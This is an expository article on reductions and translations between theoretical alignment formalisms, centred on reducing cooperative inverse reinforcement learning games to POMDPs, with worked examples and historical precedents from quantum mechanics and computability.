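# Known reductions and translations between theoretical alignment formalisms

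## What a translation between two formalisms has to preserve

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of its theoretical work uses formalisms, which are sets of mathematical objects and definitions for stating problems about agents. An agent is anything that observes, chooses and acts. Researchers have built many formalisms, including cooperative games between a human and a robot, Cartesian frames, finite factored sets, infra-Bayesian beliefs and causal influence diagrams. In several cases, someone has claimed that one formalism is just another formalism, or older mathematics, under a new name.

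A claim that formalism A is really formalism B can be very useful. If it reduces a new problem to one that engineers already know how to solve, nobody has to invent a new method. If groups with different starting points arrive at the same mathematics, they may have found something about agency that does not depend on notation. But "A is really B" can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and to judge the claim, one mostly has to find out which of them has a proof.

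### The basic objects

A Markov decision process (MDP) models one agent making a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, a water pump is either working or broken, and each day its operator can run it or repair it. Running a working pump gives a reward of 1 and breaks it with probability 0.1. Running a broken pump gives a reward of 0 and leaves it broken. Repairing the pump gives a reward of -2, and it works the next day.

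A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as "run if working, repair if broken" or "always run". The usual number for comparing policies is expected discounted reward, which is the average, over everything that might happen, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward on day t and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, and let V be the value of the repairing policy when the pump starts out working. The operator earns 1 on the first day. The next day, the pump still works with probability 0.9, and the value from then on is V. With probability 0.1 it is broken, and the value from then on is −2 + 0.9V. So V = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9V + 0.1 × (−2 + 0.9V)], which gives V ≈ 7.52. The same reasoning gives 5.26 for "always run". No policy beats the repairing one, so 7.52 is the optimal value.

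In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state, only an observation whose probabilities depend on it. Suppose the operator cannot inspect the pump and has only a gauge that is right 80 per cent of the time. The operator can no longer follow the rule "repair if broken", so a policy has to map the whole history of readings and actions to an action. The operator can condense this history into a belief, which is the probability of each state given that history. If the operator is 90 per cent sure that the pump works and the gauge then reads "broken", Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69 per cent, that it works.

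A directed acyclic graph is a set of points with arrows between some of them, in which no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Researchers often use one to record which quantities influence which. For example, a graph might have arrows from a room's temperature to the readings of two thermometers, A and B. The two readings rise and fall together, but someone who already knows the temperature gains nothing from A when predicting B. This is called conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). A different graph, with arrows from A to the temperature and from the temperature to B, implies the same conditional independence. Observations alone therefore cannot distinguish the two graphs, but holding a match to thermometer A can, because under the second graph raising A's reading warms the room.

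The last basic object is the category, a collection of objects with structure-preserving maps between them. Two maps combine into one when the first ends where the second begins, and every object has an identity map that changes nothing. For example, the objects can be lists of jobs in which some jobs must come before others, with maps that preserve these requirements. Suppose one list has two jobs in no fixed order, and another has two jobs of which one must come first. Pairing the jobs off gives a map from the unordered list to the ordered one, because the unordered list has no requirement to preserve. The reverse pairing drops the ordered list's requirement, so it is not a map in this category. The two lists match job for job but are not isomorphic, because an isomorphism needs structure-preserving maps in both directions that undo each other. A functor translates one category into another,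 taking objects to objects, maps to maps and combinations of maps to the corresponding combinations.

### Four grades of result

A re-description restates a model in another notation without proving which of its properties are preserved. For example, an operator's manual may show a pump as two circles joined by arrows, which can help a reader a good deal.

A reduction maps each problem of one kind to a problem of another kind, so that solving the new problem solves the old one. For example, a POMDP can be reduced to an MDP by replacing the hidden state with the agent's belief about it. If an operator runs a pump with two hidden states and sees only gauge readings, an optimal policy for the MDP gives the right action after any series of readings. The MDP has a larger state space, though, because the pump has only two states while the operator's belief can be any number from 0 to 1.

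An embedding represents every object of one formalism inside another while preserving the relations that matter. MDPs embed in POMDPs because every MDP is a POMDP whose observation is the state itself. An embedding is strict if the larger formalism can express more. This one is strict because it maps no MDP to a POMDP with unreliable observations, such as a model of a pump with a faulty gauge.

An equivalence is a pair of translations, one in each direction, that undo each other up to a stated notion of sameness. For example, some authors write MDPs with rewards to maximize and others with costs to minimize. Negating every reward or cost converts one kind into the other, and negating again recovers the original.

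A claim that two formalisms are equivalent can be checked only if it defines when two problems count as the same. MDPs embed in POMDPs and POMDPs reduce to MDPs, but having maps in both directions does not settle whether the two are equivalent. Suppose the pump with the faulty gauge is converted to its MDP of beliefs, and that MDP is then read as a POMDP. The result has a continuum of states and nothing hidden. It is the same problem if "same" means having the same optimal value, but not if it means having the same hidden facts and the same instruments.

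### Same value, different situation

A translation can get every number right and still lose most of what made the original problem interesting. In one model, a fair coin has landed where only Ann can see it. She lights either a left or a right lamp. Bob sees the lamps but not the coin, and calls heads or tails. Both earn 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. In another model, a single player, Carol, sees the coin and calls it herself. The translation gives Carol the combined rule that results from applying Ann's rule and then Bob's.

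Ann has four possible rules, each specifying a lamp for heads and a lamp for tails. Bob also has four, which makes sixteen pairs. Carol has four rules. The map preserves the value of all sixteen pairs, and the optimal value is 1 in both models. The reduction is sound, so we can find an optimal pair by finding Carol's best rule, picking a pair that combines to it, and giving Ann and Bob their halves.

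The translation does not preserve the players' situation. Two pairs of strategies earn 1, one in which left stands for heads and one in which right does. If Ann follows one convention and Bob the other, they earn 0, which is worse than guessing. Carol cannot have this problem because she acts alone. Nobody in her model lacks information, so it cannot be used to work out how much Bob should pay to see the coin. The causal chain also changes from coin → lamp → call to coin → call. If the power is cut, Ann and Bob's expected score drops to ½, but Carol's model cannot represent this failure because it has no lamp.

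The reduction to Carol's model is sound for working out how much a well-coordinated pair can earn, but it doesn't justify concluding that Ann and Bob will do well when they first meet.

### Six questions for a claimed translation

1. What exactly are the objects on each side? A theorem about finitely many states may fail for infinitely many, and two authors who both write "POMDP" may disagree on whether a starting belief is part of it.

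2. What is the map? A reader should be able to apply it by hand to a case as small as the coin. It also matters whether the map covers every object or only a convenient class, and whether it translates the maps between objects, as a functor does.

3. What does it preserve? Optimal value is the most common answer and a weak one. Stronger candidates are the value of every policy, the set of optimal policies, the conditional independences, the effects of interventions, and the division of choices and knowledge among the players.

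4. Does it run both ways, and if so, do the two directions undo each other under the sameness that the author has stated?

5. What does it cost in size or computing time? One way to turn a game for two into a problem for one is to let a single planner choose Ann's whole instruction sheet, with a lamp for each thing she might see. For a coin there are 2² = 4 sheets. For twenty possible sights there are 2²⁰, a little over a million. Computer scientists learned to ask about this late: according to the website Wolfram Science, attention moved only in the 1970s from plain equivalence between systems to equivalence under restricted translations, such as those that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size).

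6. Does a theorem on one side answer a question on the other? Direction matters here. If every problem of kind A reduces cheaply to a problem of kind B, then a fast algorithm for B also solves A, and a proof that A is hard shows that B is hard too. A proof that B is hard leaves A open, since the hard cases of B may be ones that no A-problem ever turns into.

### Two precedents

Almost everyone in physics accepted that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics were equivalent before anyone had fully proved it. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born, Pascual Jordan and Paul Dirac developed matrix mechanics in 1925. It describes an atom by infinite tables of numbers. Early in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published wave mechanics, which describes an atom by a continuous wave, and in March he argued that the two theories were mathematically the same. From a family of wave functions u₁, u₂, … he could compute the matrix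 for any quantity. For example, the entry for position in row j and column k is the integral of q·uⱼ(q)·uₖ(q) over all positions q. To get from matrices back to waves, he appealed to the "moment problem", the task of recovering a function from its integrals against every power of q.

Muller (1997), in *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that Schrödinger's translation from matrix mechanics back to wave mechanics failed. The relevant theorems require real, nonnegative functions, but Schrödinger's wave functions for the harmonic oscillator change sign, and some of those for the rigid rotator are complex. Muller also holds that no proof could have succeeded in March 1926, because each theory had parts with no counterpart in the other. Matrix mechanics had an equation for change over time, but Schrödinger didn't find one for wave mechanics until June. Wave mechanics had a space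 of states, which matrix mechanics lacked, and it could express statements that matrix mechanics could not, such as "the scattered electron is detected in region A". The theories also had different implications for a possible experiment, since wave mechanics spread an electron's charge through space and so allowed a detector to register a fraction of it. On Muller's account, the equivalence became provable only by 1932, after John von Neumann had finished rebuilding the theory, and it holds between the final versions.

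Perovic disputes this verdict in *Why were two theories (Matrix Mechanics and Wave Mechanics) deemed logically distinct*, replying that Schrödinger wanted something narrower, an agreement between the theories about Bohr's model of the atom, and merely sketched the reverse translation because he did not need it. The dispute is partly about what "equivalence" means. In *The Equivalence Myth of Quantum Mechanics (Addendum)*, Muller (1999) judged his own earlier definition of what Schrödinger meant by the word too weak. Taschetto and Correa da Silva (2024), in *The Dual Dynamical Foundation of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics*, doubt Muller's mathematics on one point but agree that the theories were not equivalent that March. Schrödinger's rule for turning waves into matrices is the same for every physical system. It matches the quantities of the two theories, but showing whether those quantities change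 by the same laws requires a separate proof.

They also explain why the two theories gave the same numbers for simple systems. Both contain the relation pq − qp = −iħ between momentum p and position q (ħ is a physical constant and i is the square root of −1), and the agreement follows from that relation. Arguments from convergence therefore need caution, because two formalisms may agree because of a shared ingredient, in which case their agreement is evidence about little more than that ingredient.

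The translation was still useful, though incomplete. *Quantum mechanics, radiation, and the equivalence proof* (Blum and Jähnert, 2024) traces it to Schrödinger's attempts to calculate the light that atoms emit. Taschetto and Correa da Silva point out that Schrödinger later used it to import the matrix theory's rule for the brightness of spectral lines.

The theory of computation has the stronger case. Logicians in the 1930s wanted to know which functions an effective method can calculate. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow to an answer without insight. Alonzo Church proposed the functions definable in his lambda calculus, where one obtains values by repeated substitution. Alan Turing proposed the functions that an abstract machine can compute by reading and writing symbols on a tape. *Computability and λ-definability*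 (Turing, 1937) proved that the two proposals pick out the same functions. The proof completes a circle of one-way results. Every lambda-definable function is machine-computable, every machine-computable function is general recursive (a third definition, due to Jacques Herbrand and Kurt Gödel), and an earlier proof had shown that every general recursive function is lambda-definable.

This equivalence preserves the pairing of inputs with outputs, but not the number of steps or anything else about how the calculation proceeds. The pairing was enough for the problem of deciding which formulas of first-order logic are provable. Church and Turing had each shown that no function in his own class can solve it, and because the two classes are the same, either proof applies to both.

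According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997), Church counted the agreement between two "widely different" definitions among his reasons for thinking they captured the right concept, and later logicians added many more definitions that pick out the same class. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error common to all these definitions. His worry had a precedent in the primitive recursive functions, introduced in 1923. They were a candidate for everything calculable for a few years, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside the class in 1928.

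The better answer to Kreisel is that the definitions had a common target that none of their proposers had invented. People already knew, case by case, whether a clerk could carry out a given procedure, so any definition could be tested and fail. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen, 2026) recounts that Church had nearly convinced himself that the lambda calculus could not define the function that subtracts one from a number. His student Stephen Kleene found a definition in 1932 and then kept trying harder functions, all of which turned out to be definable.

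Turing went further and argued directly from what was being formalized, calculation by a human. A human calculator can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares of paper at once, shift attention only a limited distance in one move, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing showed that his machines can do any calculation within those limits. Gödel's reaction suggests that this analysis persuaded him more than the equivalences did. He had called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church and Kleene then proved that lambda-definability coincides with general recursiveness, the notion Gödel himself had put forward, but by Kleene's account even that does not seem to have persuaded him until he saw Turing's formulation.

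Convergence without a common target of this kind supports a weaker conclusion, that a result which is the same under several encodings of the objects is not an accident of any one encoding. Chen calls this coding invariance.

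## Reducing a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game to a POMDP

In the coin game, Ann saw the coin, Bob did not, and both earned more when Bob's call matched it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a game with the same structure to define the problem of aligning a robot with a human. The human knows what she wants, the robot does not, and both receive the human's reward. The paper shows that one can find the best joint behaviour in such a game by solving a POMDP.

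Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, assuming she acts optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL for alignment. First, a robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it less than one who explains the steps and shows where the spare supplies are. In a CIRL game, the robot's payoff is the human's reward, and the human can choose her actions with the robot's learning in mind.

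### The game

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set S of world states
- a set Aᴴ of actions for the human and a set Aᴿ of actions for the robot
- a probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that depends on which θ in Θ is the true one
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the parameter
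- a discount γ.

The game starts with s₀ and θ drawn from P₀. The human sees θ, which stays fixed, while the robot knows only P₀. At each step, both see the current state, act simultaneously, and then see each other's action. The human's policy can use θ and the history of states and actions, while the robot's policy can use only the history. The history excludes rewards because observing them could reveal θ to the robot. An optimal policy pair maximizes expected discounted reward.

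Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot observes her choice, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

### Only one player has a secret

A decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP) is a POMDP in which several agents share one reward and each must act on its own observations. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP whose state is the pair (s, θ). The human observes both parts and the robot observes only s.

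*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented at a conference in 2000) proved that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents and a fixed number of steps are NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every such Dec-POMDP, and the known methods may need doubly exponential time. Single-agent POMDPs are easier, because a computer can solve them with polynomial memory and in exponential time.

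The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether a grid of a given size can be filled with square tiles of given types, following rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. In the game, two squares are picked at random. Each agent sees the position of only one of them and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to one legal tiling, for instance because they name different tiles for the same square. Since neither agent knows what the other has seen, they can be sure of never losing a point only if both have memorized the same legal tiling of the whole grid. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has over a million squares, yet the game can pick both positions in 40 steps, one random bit at a time. A single agent who saw both positions would only have to name two tiles that fit together.

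This result does not show that CIRL games are hard, because the hard Dec-POMDPs might not resemble any CIRL game. In the tiling game both agents have private observations, but in a CIRL game only the human does. Bernstein and colleagues could not classify the case of two agents who together always see the whole state. CIRL games fall within that case, because the human sees the whole state by herself.

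### The coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, give a general way to turn a problem with several controllers into a problem with one. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the controllers share. The coordinator gives each controller a prescription, which is a table with an action for each thing that controller might privately know. It gives a table rather than a single action because the right action may depend on something only that controller has seen.

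In the smallest example, two controllers both see one common bit, each also sees a private bit, and each picks one of two actions. A controller's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator can instead consider each value of the common bit separately. For each value, a controller has four possible tables mapping its private bit to an action, so there are 16 pairs of tables per value and 32 to evaluate in all.

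When the controllers act repeatedly, the coordinator's problem is a POMDP. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) explains that the coordinator's belief generally has to cover both the state and every agent's local memory. These memories can grow with each observation, but in a CIRL game they do not, because the robot has no private information and the human's only private information is θ.

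Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the coordinator's POMDP for a CIRL game as follows.

1. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The starting belief is P₀.

2. The coordinator's action is a pair (δ, aᴿ). The second part is an action for the robot, and δ is a rule that gives the human an action for each θ.

3. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and does what it prescribes. The world moves according to T, and the reward is R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ).

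4. The coordinator sees the new state and the human's action, and updates its belief. Any θ for which the rule prescribed a different action drops to probability zero, and the remaining ones keep their relative weights. The new state adds nothing about θ, because T does not depend on it.

Suppose θ in the office game can only be 0.1, 0.49 or 0.9, each with probability ⅓. Under one rule, the human makes two staples if θ is 0.1 or 0.49 and two paperclips if it is 0.9. If the coordinator sees two staples, it gives 0.1 and 0.49 a probability of ½ each. A rule with a different action for each value would reveal θ completely.

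### Whether the map runs both ways

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that every CIRL game has a corresponding POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that for any policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward. The theorem does not include the converse, that every POMDP policy is matched by some policy pair. If the converse were false, the coordinator might earn more than any human and robot could, and its best policy would be useless to them.

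The proof in the paper's appendix covers both directions. To convert a policy pair into a coordinator policy, the coordinator outputs two things after any history h of states and actions: the rule δ(θ) = πᴴ(θ; h), which gives the human's action for each θ, and the robot's action. To convert a coordinator policy back into a policy pair, the human and the robot each run a copy of it, which they can do because it uses only information that both players have. The human applies the rule to her θ, and the robot takes the action specified for it.

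The second direction holds, although the proof is terse. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016) called the proof either wrong or unclear, objecting that the robot cannot simulate the coordinator because the coordinator's action includes a decision rule for the human. But the robot can compute that rule without knowing θ, because the rule specifies an action for each possible θ. Another reviewer reasonably asked for a formal definition of the coordinator's POMDP.

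So the map preserves the value of every policy pair, which is more than the theorem's purpose requires. As written, the argument covers deterministic policies, which are enough when the only aim is to maximize expected reward, but not when the team must also keep another expected quantity, such as damage, below a limit. Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, point out that the coordinator must then choose from uncountably many prescriptions, and avoid the reduction for this reason.

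Corollary 1 follows from the standard fact that an optimal POMDP policy needs only the current belief. There is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the state and the robot's belief about θ, and the human's action depends only on these and θ itself. This may be the most useful part of the result for robot designers, since it justifies methods that track the belief and discard the history that produced it.

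### What the reduction costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reduction as an exponential saving over general Dec-POMDPs. That is fair for the hidden states, but the coordinator has many actions. Each one pairs a robot action with a rule that assigns a human action to every θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| in total. With three human actions and three robot actions, that is 3³ × 3 = 81 for three values of θ and 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 for ten. If θ can be any number between 0 and 1, as in the original office game, there are infinitely many rules. Exact methods for POMDPs scale badly with the number of actions, so in practice the reduction alone could solve only very small games.

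*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows that a planner does not need to search through the rules. Value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, works backwards from the last step. At each step it builds plans that specify an action now and a follow-up for each possible observation, and it stores the value of every plan in every hidden state. The Bellman update is the formula that computes these values from the ones already stored. When the planner evaluates a robot plan, it therefore already has the robot's response to each human action and the value of that response for each θ, so it can compute the human's best action directly.

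In the office game with three values of θ, one possible robot plan is to make 90 staples if the human makes two staples, 50 of each if the human makes one of each, and 90 paperclips if the human makes two paperclips. The table gives the pair's total reward under this plan.

| θ | Human makes two staples | Human makes one of each | Human makes two paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.80 | 51.00 | 9.20 |
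| 0.49 | 46.92 | 51.00 | 45.08 |
| 0.9 | 9.20 | 51.00 | 82.80 |

A rule for the human picks one entry from each row, which gives 27 rules, and the value of a rule is the average of its three entries. Nobody has to compare 27 averages to find the best one, because taking the largest entry in each row is enough. Here that gives (82.80 + 51.00 + 82.80) / 3 = 72.20. In general, if b(θ) is the belief and Q(θ, a) is the table entry for action a,

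max over rules δ of Σ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) × max over actions a of Q(θ, a).

The shortcut keeps the optimum because the human knows θ, so her choice in one row doesn't limit her choice in another, and the planner discards only entries that no optimal rule would use given the robot's plan. The planner still has to search over robot plans, but at each step it chooses among the robot's 3 actions instead of the coordinator's 81. Malik and colleagues prove that this reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, which is 27 here. In their notation, the reward depends only on the state. When it also depends on the human's action, as in the office game, the immediate reward has to go inside the maximum, as in the table.

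The resulting problem with three actions is not an ordinary POMDP, because its transition probabilities cannot be specified before planning starts. The chance of seeing each human action depends on what the robot plans to do afterwards. The work of Malik and colleagues is therefore best described as a faster algorithm for the coordinator's problem, not as a reduction of CIRL games to smaller POMDPs that any existing solver could take as input.

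In the cooking task used to measure the speed-up, the human wants one of several recipes, the robot does not know which, and at each step both can add one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. With two ingredients each player has three actions, so three recipes give the case of 81 actions against 3. In that case standard value iteration took about 395 seconds and the new version took 0.11 seconds, roughly 3,500 times faster. With two recipes the times were 4.4 and 0.07 seconds. With four or more recipes the standard method ran out of memory (16 gigabytes), while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. The 3,500-fold speed-up is far larger than the factor of 27 that the theorem gives for a single step, presumably because each step builds its plans from those of the step before, so the savings multiply.

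The same change also helps approximate solvers, but by less. On a task with four ingredients and four recipes, after 30,000 samples, POMCP, a method that samples possible futures, reached an average value of 0.43 and the modified version reached 0.63. The spread between runs was about 0.2 for both.

### Humans who make mistakes

In the coordinator's POMDP, the human follows her rule without error. The modified update can drop this assumption because it computes the value of each action to the human, and can then give each action a probability instead of assuming she takes the best one. Malik and colleagues require only that these probabilities depend on the values. In one common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), and a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the middle row of the table, a human makes one of each 98 per cent of the time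 with β = 1 and 45 per cent of the time with β = 0.1.

This extension loses the guarantee of optimality, which Malik and colleagues do not discuss. Their proof relies on the human always taking her best action, and with a human who errs, value iteration can miss the best robot plan. Suppose that she has β = 0.1 and two actions, and that the robot's best follow-ups are worth 30 after the first action and 0 after the second. She picks the second about 5 per cent of the time, and the pair's expected reward is 28.6. If the robot instead planned a follow-up worth −20 after the second action, she would pick that action less than 1 per cent of the time, and the expected reward would rise to 29.7. Value iteration never finds this plan because it discards the follow-up worth −20 in favour of a better one. The method therefore does not maximize expected reward over all plans, though the omission may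 be welcome, since few people would want a robot that makes such threats.

In simulations with four recipes, Malik and colleagues varied how the human behaved and what kind of human the robot expected. Humans who chose their actions to inform the robot got the right recipe over 90 per cent of the time, even when they made mistakes. Humans who acted as though they were alone succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, or about 40 per cent if they also made mistakes. The robot's expectations mattered much less than whether the human taught. Averaged over the four kinds of human, three of the four robots succeeded about 76 per cent of the time and the fourth 66 per cent. A robot trained on CIRL did barely better than one trained to expect a rational human acting alone.

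### Paperclips, staples and teaching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use the office game to show where IRL fits into their framework. The human gives one demonstration, and then the robot works alone. Suppose she demonstrates as an expert, meaning that she takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the robot. The robot's best response is to use IRL to infer which values of θ would explain her action, and then to maximize the average reward over those values. Because the reward here is linear in θ, this is the same as acting as if θ equalled its average. IRL is therefore the robot's best response to one particular human policy, which leaves open whether that policy is a good one.

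Let θ again be uniform on [0, 1]. The expert makes two staples if θ is below ½ and two paperclips if it is above. After seeing two staples, the robot believes that θ lies between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × ¾ = 67.5 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. The pair therefore ends up with 92 of whichever item the expert prefers, worth 92 × max(θ, 1 − θ). The average of max(θ, 1 − θ) is ¾, so the expected total is 69.

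The human can do better than the expert policy. At θ = 0.49 she slightly prefers staples, and the expert policy leads to 92 staples, worth 46.92. If she makes one of each item instead, she gives up 0.02 at once, but the robot responds by making 50 of each, and the total is worth 51 whatever θ is. This beats 92(1 − θ) when θ is above 41/92 and 92θ when θ is below 51/92. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, the thresholds that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report. Making 50 of each is still the robot's best response, because θ now averages ½ when she makes one of each, so 90 of either item would be worth only 45 on average.

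The paper does not give the expected total, but it follows from the paper's figures. The advantage over the expert policy is 51 − 46 = 5 at θ = ½ and falls linearly to zero at both thresholds. Plotted against θ, the advantage forms a triangle with base 10/92 and height 5. The triangle's area is 25/92, or about 0.27, so the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.27.

That gain is small. If the robot learned nothing, it would make 50 of each, and the expected total, including the human's own two items, would be 51.5. If the robot were told θ, the total would be 69.28. An ordinary expert demonstration therefore brings most of the benefit, and teaching adds nearly all of the rest. Too much teaching can lower the total. If the human made one of each whenever θ was between ⅓ and ⅔, the total would be 68.11, which is worse than not teaching.

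One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the example works only because the human and the robot have different abilities. It does depend on that difference, because if the robot could make only the same three batches as the human, a mixed batch would never beat two of the preferred item, and the expert policy would be optimal. Other tasks do not depend on such a difference. In a grid simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human steers the robot during the demonstration, and the robot then steers itself with the same moves. The expert policy goes straight to the best spot and stays there, while the teaching policy visits every area of high reward. With three features determining the reward, the robot fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching demonstrations. With ten features, the shortfalls were 16.1 and 4.3.

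The POMDP gives the correct value, 69.27, and the correct thresholds, and it explains why teaching is worthwhile. The coordinator gains information by using a rule that sometimes has the human make one of each. This lowers the first-round reward by about 0.006 on average and improves the robot's batch in the second round by about 0.278.

But the coordinator does not teach anyone. It chooses the human's rule and so knows what each of her actions will mean, whereas the real robot needs some other way to know the rule. This is easy in the office game, where even a robot that wrongly assumes the human is an expert will respond correctly. When she makes one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly ½ and makes 50 of each, so she can start teaching without any prior agreement.

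In the cooking task, by contrast, the optimal solution for two recipes, soup and a sandwich, has a human who wants soup add tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need. If she wants the sandwich, she does nothing. Waiting gets her no closer to a sandwich, and it informs the robot only because the robot knows that she would have added tomatoes if she wanted soup. Both signals are part of an optimal rule, and the POMDP does not distinguish a signal that a newcomer would understand from one that works only if both players already expect it.

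## Where the POMDP reduction depends on its assumptions

In the cooking task, the robot could interpret waiting as a request for a sandwich only because both players already expected it to mean that. The coordinator's POMDP assumes this kind of shared understanding. It also assumes that the human carries out her part of the plan, that she can see everything the robot sees, and that both players know the game before it starts.

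### Agreement before the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that finding an optimal policy pair is not the same as solving a CIRL game. The value of an optimal pair is what the human and the robot can earn if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. If a game has several optimal pairs, the human may follow her half of one while the robot follows its half of another, and they may do badly, as Ann and Bob could with their lamps. Solving the POMDP yields one optimal policy, which may not be the one the human has in mind. The 2016 paper leaves this problem to later work.

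The reduction also depends on the human and the robot agreeing on a convention before she learns θ. Suppose the human wants one of three objects, with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. She can send one of two signals, and both players earn 1 if the robot fetches the right object. Their best convention gives each of the two likely objects its own signal, which earns 0.9 on average but nothing when she wants the third. If she already knew that she wanted the third object, she would prefer a different convention, but she could not propose it because she can send only those two signals.

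Sometimes the players can each work out a convention without agreeing on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove this in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* for a class of assistance games they call action-separable. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The human places the third block and the robot places the last. For shape A, the third block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

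Suppose the robot assumes that the human builds as if she were alone, so that she always puts her block at the side if she wants A and does so half the time if she wants B. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). With b = ¼ this is 0.4, so the robot still finishes shape B. It also finishes B if the block is on top. A human who wants A therefore cannot get it, however rational the robot takes her to be.

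One round of best responses solves the problem. The human first works out how this naive robot would respond. In the model, the robot sometimes picks the option it thinks less likely, so if she wants B, her best move is to put her block on top, which rules out A. The robot then works out that a human who reasons this way puts a block at the side only if she wants A. Each shape now has its own signal, so the pair builds the right one every time.

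The players reached this convention without either proposing it, but both had to start from the same model of a human acting alone and reason the same number of steps beyond it. If the human does act alone, the extra reasoning makes the robot less accurate. With b = ¼, the naive robot always builds B and is right 75 per cent of the time. The more sophisticated robot misreads half of the humans who want B, so it is right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the more sophisticated robot because it leaves the human able to get either shape.

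### A fixed human policy

A designer can avoid the coordination problem by predicting the human's actions instead of choosing them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit Rohin Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which they call an assistance POMDP.

Its hidden state is still the pair (s, θ), but the human is now part of the environment. If her policy πᴴ gives each action a probability that depends on s and θ, then

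P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ over aᴴ of πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

The robot observes the new state and the human's action, and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. It chooses only aᴿ, whereas the coordinator also chose a rule for the human, so the case with 81 coordinator actions has only 3 robot actions here. Unlike in the faster algorithm of Malik and colleagues, the probability of each human action does not depend on the robot's later plans, so any POMDP solver can be used.

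The map preserves the value of every robot policy when paired with this fixed human policy, πᴴ. The optimum may be lower than the value of the best pair of human and robot policies. In the office game, the best response to an expert demonstrator has a value of 69, while the best pair has a value of 69.27. The difference comes from teaching. Solving the assistance POMDP optimizes only the robot's policy, so the human teaches only if πᴴ already includes teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this the key difference between CIRL and the hidden-goal MDP, an earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues that, like the assistance POMDP, treats the human as part of the environment.

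Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the human's action depends only on the state and θ, and they cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The corollary in that paper is weaker, because it lets her action depend on the robot's belief as well. To see why the belief can matter, suppose that θ has four possible values, the human has two actions, the state never changes, and the robot earns a reward at each step by guessing θ. Two signals can identify θ if the second distinguishes between the two values that the first left possible. A human who considers only the state and θ cannot tell whether she has already sent the first signal, so she can only repeat it or choose at random. The assumption therefore excludes the policy that identifies θ with two signals.

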